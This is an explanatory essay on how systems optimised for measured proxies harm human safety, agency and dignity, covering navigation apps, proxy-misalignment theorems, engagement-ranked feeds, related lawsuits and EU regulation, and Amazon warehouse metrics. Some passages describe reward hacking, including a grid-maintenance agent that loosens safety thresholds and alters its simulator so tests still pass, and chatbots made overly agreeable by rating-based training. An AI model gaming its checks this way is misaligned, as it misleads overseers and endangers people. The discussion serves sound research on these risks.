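# How AI systems optimised for measured value can harm human safety, agency and dignity

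## Optimising for measured value, and what safety, agency and dignity mean

Many AI systems work by optimisation, which means they repeatedly adjust their outputs to raise a number. The number may be the minutes people spend watching videos, the parcels a warehouse ships in an hour, the money a welfare office recovers from fraud, or the share of a chatbot's answers that users like. It usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as enjoyment, prompt delivery, honest use of public money or good advice. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy have argued that systems built to raise such numbers can injure people, weaken their control over their own lives and treat them without respect. Some also argue that the harm can get worse as the systems get better at raising the numbers.

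The designers' objective for a navigation app, for example, is to get drivers to their destinations quickly. A computer cannot act on an objective stated in ordinary words, so the designers pick a measured value, such as the minutes each trip takes. The app then works through a feedback loop in which phones in cars report how fast traffic is moving, the app changes the routes it recommends, and drivers who follow them change the traffic that the phones report next. This loop does not require any understanding of cities. Noise in a side street does not affect the routes unless it slows the cars down.

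### People outside the objective

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) call software of this kind "optimisation systems" in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. Older information systems mostly store and sort records about the world, while an optimisation system also acts on the world, measures the effect, and acts again. Such systems set ride-hailing prices, plan driving routes, make loan decisions and select online advertisements. The companies that run them generally choose the measured value with their own returns in mind.

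These researchers are interested in negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, like smoke from a factory. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Leonia, a New Jersey town just outside one of the bridges into New York City. As the navigation app Waze gained users, it sent more of them through Leonia whenever the highway was slow, and the streets filled up at rush hour. The town briefly closed its roads to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. The detour was faster, so by Waze's own measure nothing had gone wrong. Overdorf and colleagues point out that Waze also had no explicit way to get feedback from people who were affected by its routes but didn't use the app.

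They list other side effects besides neglect of non-users. Providers may serve high-value customers and neglect the rest, run experiments whose risks fall on the public, or deploy a system in a place unlike the one its data came from. A system can reach high average accuracy at the expense of accuracy for minorities. It can also find a shortcut that raises its score without doing the intended task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The pursuit of better predictions also tends to concentrate personal data in a few hands.

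Kulynych and colleagues define the externality formally. Let B be the true benefit to everyone a system affects. The provider chooses the system's settings using its own estimate of B, and the externality is the difference in B between those settings and the ones it would have chosen had it known B exactly. For one class of well-behaved functions, a small error in the estimate produces a loss that grows roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Better knowledge would not always help, though. A surveillance system that recognises faces of every skin colour equally well still takes some privacy from everyone, because the goal itself is harmful.

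This is also why Overdorf and colleagues dislike the word "accident", which AI safety researchers often use for a badly chosen objective. A provider may know about the side effects and keep the objective because it is profitable. Their evidence, largely press reports and a lawsuit, is enough to show that the word "accident" leaves out such cases, but not how often companies cause harm knowingly.

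People affected by these systems have resisted by changing the inputs. Residents have reported false road closures to Waze, and Uber drivers have switched off their apps together until the software detected a shortage and raised fares. Kulynych and colleagues want to develop such tactics into a discipline, and they worked out an example for Leonia using a street map of 661 road segments. In their model, the app starts sending drivers through the town once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town used speed bumps or traffic lights to make chosen streets take 75 per cent longer to drive, it could prevent the detours until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour, but residents' own trips would also take longer.

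### When more optimisation makes people worse off

Leonia's residents were not the app's intended users. A stronger worry is that optimisation can also hurt the person it is supposed to serve. Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide between speed, x, and care, y. The true worth of its work is √x + √y. The square roots express diminishing returns, so the first unit of care adds much more than the ninth. Software scores the team on x alone.

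| Speed, care | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 4.24 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving the first three units from care to speed makes the team's work more valuable, and a manager who checked at (5, 5) would correctly conclude that the score had helped. After that, the score keeps rising at the same rate while the worth of the work falls, so the score doesn't show where the decline begins. At (8, 2), the work is worth the same as it was at the start. At (10, 0), the team has a perfect score, but its work is worth about a quarter less than before the optimisation.

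Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine a fixed score that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine raises that score as high as possible. The first step of the proof shows that every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score further by shifting a little from that attribute to a scored one, so it would not yet have reached its final state.

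By the main theorem, the person's overall utility falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad (diminishing returns can ensure this), and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The team example shows only the reversal, because care stops at zero and the worth can never drop below 3.16. Unlimited loss requires an omitted good that can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content feed with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), and whichever two they put in the score, the gains came first and the losses later.

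As mathematics the result is secure, so the argument is about whether its assumptions describe anything real. Actual systems stop well short of the highest possible score, and actual companies change their targets. The theorem allows for this, in that its bad ending requires a fixed score and nobody stepping in. The same paper shows that a person who keeps revising the score can come out ahead. In the team example, at (2, 8), a little extra speed adds about twice as much worth as the care it displaces. A sensible manager would therefore score speed until the two are level, at (5, 5), and then stop. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not get in the way of the checking. (Another fix, forbidding the machine to touch any omitted attribute, works on paper, but someone would have to know what had been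 omitted.)

Another gap matters more for present systems. In the model, the person who sets the score also suffers from it and can switch it off. In Leonia, the provider could correct the routes but had little reason to, and the residents who suffered from them could not switch them off.

The assumptions become harder to dismiss as AI systems become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed scores that depend on outcomes, using the example of a software agent that maintains the code of an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent can therefore improve its score by loosening the thresholds and then altering the simulator so that the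 tests still pass. This reduces the number of power cuts but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would probably never get a change to the code accepted.

Engineers can patch any one trick after they spot it. The theorem concerns all the others, and it sets a minimum on how much information a safe score must contain. The minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the designers must supply because most outcomes will prove unreachable. That number is 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most reachable outcome if it tried. If p is one in a million, the designers need about a million fallbacks.

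The basic theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Human values are not like that, and a system that learns from human judgements can surely generalise to some extent. Marklund and colleagues offer a second theorem in which outcomes come in clusters of equal value, and argue that the multiplier stays large, though only for a simplified case. They also prove that if the agent has to stay close enough to harmless default behaviour, even a score with very little information in it can leave people better off than no AI at all. This result extends the (5, 5) point to a far more general setting.

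### Safety and agency

Safety, agency and dignity are three of the goods a score can omit, and each needs a definition. Safety means freedom from physical, psychological and serious material harm. Losing a home is serious material harm, but a late parcel is not. The definition includes psychological harm because so many optimisation systems reach people only through a screen. For example, a feed ranked for engagement might leave someone frightened, sleepless or dependent, and those are injuries even when no bodily harm follows.

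Agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims, judge for themselves and shape their future by acting. It is valuable partly because it gets results. People tend to know their own circumstances best, and Kulynych and colleagues rely on this when they give their countermeasures to residents and drivers, who can see their own interests better than a provider can model them. The repair in the speed-and-care example also depends on agency, because somebody has to notice that care is slipping and have the standing to change the score.

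The other reason is that people value agency for itself. Imagine software that chose a woman's job, home and friends, and chose better than she would have. The argument from results would have nothing left to object to. Many people would still feel that something had gone missing, since the life would no longer be her own doing. A philosopher who holds that only well-being matters will deny this, and ordinary habits give the denial some support, because people hand decisions to doctors and route planners every day without feeling diminished. Delegating is itself a choice. What probably separates harmless delegation from a loss of agency is whether she can take the decision back, and whether the aims behind it are still hers. (Some researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough for a system to optimise it.)

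### Dignity, and the objection that it adds nothing

Dignity is the standing of every person as someone who may not be treated merely as a means or as a data point. The classic source is Immanuel Kant, who in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contrasted dignity with price, since what has a price can be exchanged for something of equal value and what has dignity cannot. Passengers do no wrong by using a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but they would if they treated the driver as nothing more than that. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* traces Kant's notion to the human capacity for reason and moral choice, and stresses that on his view nobody can lose their dignity or have less of it than others, so an insult fails to respect a person's dignity but does not reduce it.

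Kant's view of dignity is hard to reconcile with optimisation. In the formula √x + √y, enough speed can make up for any loss of care. If a designer added a third term for dignity, the formula would no longer ignore it, but it would give dignity a price, which is an error on Kant's view. A Kantian would rather treat dignity as a limit on what the system may do, whatever the score.

Another approach to dignity starts from the experience of being humiliated. In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit called a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people, meaning that they give nobody a sound reason to feel their self-respect injured. On this view, respect requires at least not humiliating people. This is a practical standard because people can often recognise humiliation without first agreeing on what makes human beings valuable. *A human right to assisted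 dying* describes a catalogue of such experiences compiled by a researcher named Mann. It ranges from rape and a slap in the face to a doctor who avoids eye contact, and it includes being reduced to a member of a group, even without malice. Statistical scoring reduces people in this way by design, because it judges each person by the records of others who resemble them. Not every insurance quote is a humiliation, however. Much depends on what the score decides and whether the person can challenge it.

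Some ethicists think the concept of dignity is unnecessary. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" in the *British Medical Journal*, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy and that medical ethics could drop it without losing anything. If she is right, there is no need to list dignity separately from agency.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the most direct reply to Macklin's claim that dignity is only autonomy. If the claim were true, slavery that a person freely agreed to would not violate dignity, and neither would dire poverty. The paper argues that only some libertarians would accept this conclusion. Macklin's proposal could be amended by adding basic rights to autonomy, but some authors have wanted to do away with rights too, for much the same reasons. The paper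 concedes that the word "dignity" could be dropped if "intrinsic value" replaced it. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, responds to the charge that dignity is vague by arguing that "autonomy" is vague too, and that people use it as a slogan just as freely. The review also finds that dignity covers social and relational matters that autonomy does not.

Some people have no autonomy to respect. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, considers three infants with devastating brain damage, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, whom British courts allowed to die "with dignity". The philosopher Suzy Killmister, in her own answer to Macklin, had defined dignity as the capacity to uphold one's principles. Her definition excludes the infants from dignity, though not from moral concern. Ryan instead uses what the philosopher Stephen Darwall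 calls recognition respect, which means giving a fact about someone its proper weight in one's deliberations and acting accordingly. Treating a patient with dignity then means deliberating properly about them, so dignity is neither one more consideration to weigh nor an absolute constraint.

Ryan admits that this account does not settle which facts count, and leaves that to established practice. It still fits optimisation systems fairly well. If a designer builds a system with no input for a fact about a person that plainly matters, nobody gives that fact due weight at any stage.

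The strength of Macklin's objection depends on how broadly "respect for persons" is defined. If it already forbids humiliating people and treating them as data points, the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. If it only means respecting their choices, the replies to Macklin succeed, and "dignity" names the complaint of someone whom an institution has treated as a data point without injuring them or taking away any of their options.

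### One system, many domains

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that writes, advises and programs, can go wrong in all its uses at once. Separate tools tend to fail separately, so a routing app that crowds a street doesn't also affect the legal advice people get. Developers train chatbots partly on a reward signal that reflects what users like. If that makes a model too agreeable, the same agreeableness affects its advice to people with chest pain, people about to sign a contract and people planning to quit a job. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, each new domain also adds attributes that people care about, and the score omits more and more of them unless developers expand it.

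Supervision is still divided by profession and industry. Medical boards discipline doctors, bar associations discipline lawyers, and financial supervisors oversee banks. None of them oversees everything a chatbot does, and a chatbot has no professional licence to revoke. However, a developer can correct a flaw in one model for all its users at once, and a regulator can find one company more easily than ten thousand clinics. This is partly why the EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models.

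*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) shows how the research literature classifies such harms. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The average framework covered only eight of the subdomains. The repository does not estimate how likely or severe each risk is, and a category may have many entries only because researchers write about it often. Its entry on governance failure describes the supervision problem in more detail: nobody is sure who is liable when an AI system does damage, rules take longer to write than models take to change, and companies know far more about their systems than regulators do.

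Another entry, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. The decisions people delegate range from small ones, such as what to eat, to choices about careers and relationships. People who stop practising judgement may get worse at it, and their lives may drift from what they had wanted. The entry also covers organisations, which may hand decisions to software simply to cut costs or keep up with competitors.

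The entry on the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers systems that produce art, music, writing or code so cheaply that people can no longer make a living from it, or that lead the public to think less of the skill involved. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples is an AI system that uses Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art in its designs without regard for what the symbols mean. Kant's distinction fits this example closely, because the system treats the art as interchangeable and the people who make the art do not. Yet none of the 24 subdomains is named for dignity. The nearest are this one and the entry on unfair discrimination, which includes portraying groups as less deserving of respect. The scheme has no obvious place for a person whom a system humiliates without discriminating against them or taking their work.

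## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they have a reason to keep people on their apps for as long as possible. Many of them rank posts for engagement, meaning user actions that software can count, such as liking, replying and lingering. Engagement is a proxy for what users find enjoyable or worthwhile, and like other measured values, it can rise even as users find their feeds less enjoyable or worthwhile. Experiments on feeds have mostly tested effects on agency, meaning what people come to think and whom they choose to follow. Courts and regulators have been more concerned with the safety of young users.

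### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app such as X or TikTok, its software gathers a pool of posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the person is to respond to each post in various ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. The software combines the predictions into a score for each post, typically by multiplying each prediction by a weight the company has chosen and adding up the results. It then puts the highest-scoring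 posts at the top of the feed.

Suppose a feed counts a like as 1 and a reply, whether friendly or furious, as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like from you and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An insulting political post has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 and appears above the photo.

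Feeds ranked for engagement use people's responses to one ranking as training data for the next. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this loop on 1,534 people. Each participant saw ten news articles about the same event, clicked on one, and reported whether they would like or share it. In the neutral condition, a click gave the article one point of popularity and everybody saw the same ranking. In the other condition, a like or share added 100 points, and people on the left, centre and right each saw a ranking based only on their own group's choices. Compared with the neutral condition, left- and right-leaning people clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often and on centrist articles 15 to 20 per cent less often.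 The choices of people in the centre barely changed.

An earlier round with 432 people and randomly ordered lists helps explain this. People were about 9 per cent more likely to click on an article for each place it rose in the list, and they favoured articles from their own side. Those with the strongest views liked or shared what they read about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else. Their likes therefore move extreme articles towards the top, where people with more moderate views click on them partly because of their position. The experiment changed the reward and the personalisation together, so it can't separate their effects, though the team's simulations suggest that personalisation matters more. It also took place in an artificial setting and measured clicks rather than opinions.

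### The experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on opinions, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, since it was the default, and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

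The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
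| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than 55 per cent of it. The shift is small, but it happened over only seven weeks, and X has tens of millions of American users. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

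To find out why switching off the algorithm had so little effect, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts by political activists (about 27 per cent, compared with 22) and of conservative posts (about 17 per cent, compared with 15). People who saw more of these posts began to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, so the activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

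An earlier experiment may have missed the political effects of feed algorithms because it only switched the algorithm off. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the apps, but their attitudes did not detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. On X, switching the algorithm off had no effect either. If the algorithm influences people early and that influence lasts through the accounts they follow, switching it off later will not reveal the effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find some political effects. This fits their explanation, because those people stopped seeing the accounts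 they followed.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but these people might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they want to control what they see. The test of switching on the ranked feed involved only about 1,200 people, and the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Meta's feeds may also have less political influence than X's.

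It is unclear whether X's algorithm favoured conservative content because it was optimised for engagement or because of the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever political content gets the most engagement, which happened to be conservative in that period. This view has some support from an earlier study, which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company.

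The feed's influence on people's opinions is more troubling for agency than a newspaper's because it is hard to undo, even though a person who follows an activist has still chosen to do so. Users of X could change the setting back in a moment, but the experiment found no evidence that this reversed the algorithm's earlier effect on their opinions.

### Whether engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those reported in surveys "stated". Someone may say in a survey that they want long articles about pensions but spend the evening watching dog videos, and insisting that the survey answer is their real preference would be a little patronising. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the ranked timeline than on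 the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see the tweets that the platform's algorithm picked for them. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all of these in a mixed order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked.

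This is good evidence against treating engagement as endorsement, at least for politics. The audit is weaker evidence against the timeline as a whole, since readers felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. It also conflicts slightly with the experiment on X, which found no lasting change in hostility after seven weeks. Perhaps a nasty tweet briefly worsens people's feelings without changing their settled attitudes.

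*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied young adults. Participants scrolled through eight posts for a minute, reacting as they normally would, and then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more than with unreliable ones. In later interviews, 20 of them arranged a feed for an imaginary person of about their own age, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist. These feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were. Most participants put accuracy and a balance of views ahead of entertainment. One said the engagement feed "strips users of their individuality", which is closer to a complaint about dignity than about bad content.

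The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who showed no gap and set a low threshold for having one. A participant qualified by engaging with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins. Participants were also arranging a feed for somebody else, and people may be more high-minded when they do that than when they choose for themselves. Four of the 20 ended up imitating the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would, but the other two wanted a trustworthy feed and could not tell which outlets were reliable.

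Revealed preference is also hard to rely on because the ranking helps to produce the behaviour it learns from. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people clicked on articles partly because other people's likes had moved those articles up the list. On X, people followed activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and those follows would then look like independent choices. The argument from revealed preference is weakest when the software treats a pause or a moment of anger as a request for more, and strongest when people deliberately seek something out. Milli and colleagues note, for example, that people who watch extreme channels on YouTube often reach them through subscriptions or links from other sites.

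### The Los Angeles verdict and the evidence on mental health

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable, finding that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified only as KGM or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

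Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features, particularly infinite scroll, which loads posts endlessly, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. These features affect how long people stay more than which posts they see, so the verdict challenges engagement ranking less directly than it might appear. The features and the ranking can still serve the same goal.

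Meta argued that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, and lawyers for both companies objected throughout the trial that the case was straying into content that Section 230 protects. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither had set out its arguments by then. Thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting, so the appeals matter well beyond the $6 million in this case. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children and set a $375 million penalty, which Meta said it would appeal.

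Researchers disagree about whether feeds cause mental illness in general, a question a jury doesn't have to settle to decide that a company's negligence harmed one woman. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Such correlations can't establish causes in either direction. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to establishing a cause by comparing US colleges that got access to Facebook at different times, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. But most of those colleges got Facebook before it had a news feed, so engagement ranking can hardly have been responsible.

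The experiment on X isolates ranking better, and it found no significant effect on well-being. But it is weak evidence about someone like Kaley, because its participants were about 50 years old on average and it compared two versions of the same app over a few weeks.

An average could also hide severe harm to a few people. European officials investigating TikTok deliberately looked at videos that were neither illegal nor against the platform's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports their argument that watching hundreds of such videos can be damaging, especially to young and vulnerable people, even when each video is harmless on its own. If so, the harm comes from the sequence, which software that scores each video separately does not measure.

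Martin also describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of users, which included him. This is a grim example of experiments whose risks fall on the public. One boy's death can't show what the videos caused, but comparing the control group with other users might reveal more about cause and effect than most published research.

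### Changing what the feed optimises

The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which does not score posts for engagement. Platforms can offer one as an option, as X does, but most people in the X experiment had kept the default algorithmic feed. People who switched to the chronological feed during the experiment kept seeing posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led them to follow. A chronological option probably protects people better if they have it from the start.

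Another approach is to rank posts by what users say they value. Milli and colleagues simulated this by building a timeline for each participant from the tweets that person had rated most valuable. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked timeline, but they may also have shown people more posts that matched their views. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study did not become more one-sided, although the researchers had supplied a politically balanced pool of posts. No platform can ask people about every post. Kim's participants suggested sliders and a choice of algorithms, and one observed that existing controls are often hidden in the settings. Stated approval can also mislead when a company optimises for it, as has happened with chatbots trained on user ratings.

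European Union regulators are trying to force changes through the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised feed, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, where the features at issue also included notifications, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission*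 (2026).

On 6 November the European Commission challenged how TikTok ranks its "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Martin writes that officials told reporters this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. They also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, which suggests that TikTok's current way of collecting stated preferences has little lasting effect.

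None of these findings is final. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok has rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can examine and challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't manipulate the results. The secrecy is sensible, but it means outside researchers can't yet judge how strong the case is.

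The Commission also wants new laws. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. Children of 13 and 14 could use only restricted accounts under a guardian's control, for up to an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

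The KIDS Act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might try to comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight. The rule would not change adults' feeds. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

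## Software that sets the pace of work in warehouses and on delivery platforms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, rate and discipline workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as software that fully or partly automates what managers used to do, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). Warehouse workers and couriers risk their income if they ignore this software, whereas social media users can close an app they dislike. Much of the evidence about physical harm comes from Amazon's warehouses, while the arguments about dignity mainly concern platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, where an app can hire and dismiss people who never meet a manager.

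### How the software manages people

Amazon's software gets much of its data from scanners. In a robotic warehouse, robots bring tall containers of goods to a worker called a picker, who takes out each item, scans it and puts it in a bin. Each scan records what the picker did and when. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), gives the fullest account of how Amazon uses these records. Amazon measures the tasks a worker completes per hour (the "rate"), the seconds between scans ("takt time") and the minutes the worker is inactive. Workers told the committee that they had to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or seal as many as 600 small envelopes, one every six seconds.

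Platforms collect similar data from workers' phones. The table gives typical measured values at each step.

| Step | Amazon warehouse | Delivery or driving platform |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Packages processed against the day's goal | Minutes until pick-up or delivery |
| Setting pace or pay | Items per hour, seconds between scans | Cost of getting someone to accept the job |
| Monitoring | Minutes without activity | Location, share of offers accepted |
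| Scoring | Rank among people doing the same job | Customer ratings, cancellations |
| Disciplining | Place in the slowest 5 per cent, idle minutes | Rating below a cut-off, suspected fraud |

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. Each week it compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, which the company says is rare. But if everyone in a building worked 10 per cent faster, 5 per cent of them would still be the slowest. Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what workers at each site achieve. But some of those workers are hurrying to stay out of the bottom group, so the expectations partly reflect behaviour that the system itself has produced, as the rankings in an engagement-ranked feed do. In 2020 Amazon flagged the slowest workers only if they were also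 working at half the expected rate or less. Such a rule can weaken this effect, but the committee could not establish whether it still applies.

Idle time can also lead to a warning. One worker had 48 idle minutes one morning in December 2023 and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking to and from the toilet across a warehouse of about a million square feet, and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

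### Injuries at Amazon

US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid or lead to time off or restricted duties. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.5 such injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with an industry average of 4.8. The Senate HELP Committee also found that in every year from 2017 to 2023, Amazon's rate was nearly double the combined rate for all other companies' warehouses.

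Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average injury rate was 5.4, because its own warehouses in this comparison have about 1,400 on average. But Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of the people who work in US warehouses of that size, so the average largely reflects its own rate. Large warehouses run by other companies had a rate of 3.8, according to The Nation (2024). Amazon objected that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. It does better in the courier and express delivery category, where its rate was 6.3 and the industry average was 9.7.

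*Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found that Amazon employed 39 per cent of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56 per cent of the industry's serious injuries, meaning those that led to time off or lighter duties. The coalition has an interest in the result, but it used data that Amazon and other employers had submitted to OSHA, the federal safety agency. Across Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites, the injury rates per 100 full-time workers were as follows.

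| Type of injury | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off work | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Lighter duties | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.0 |

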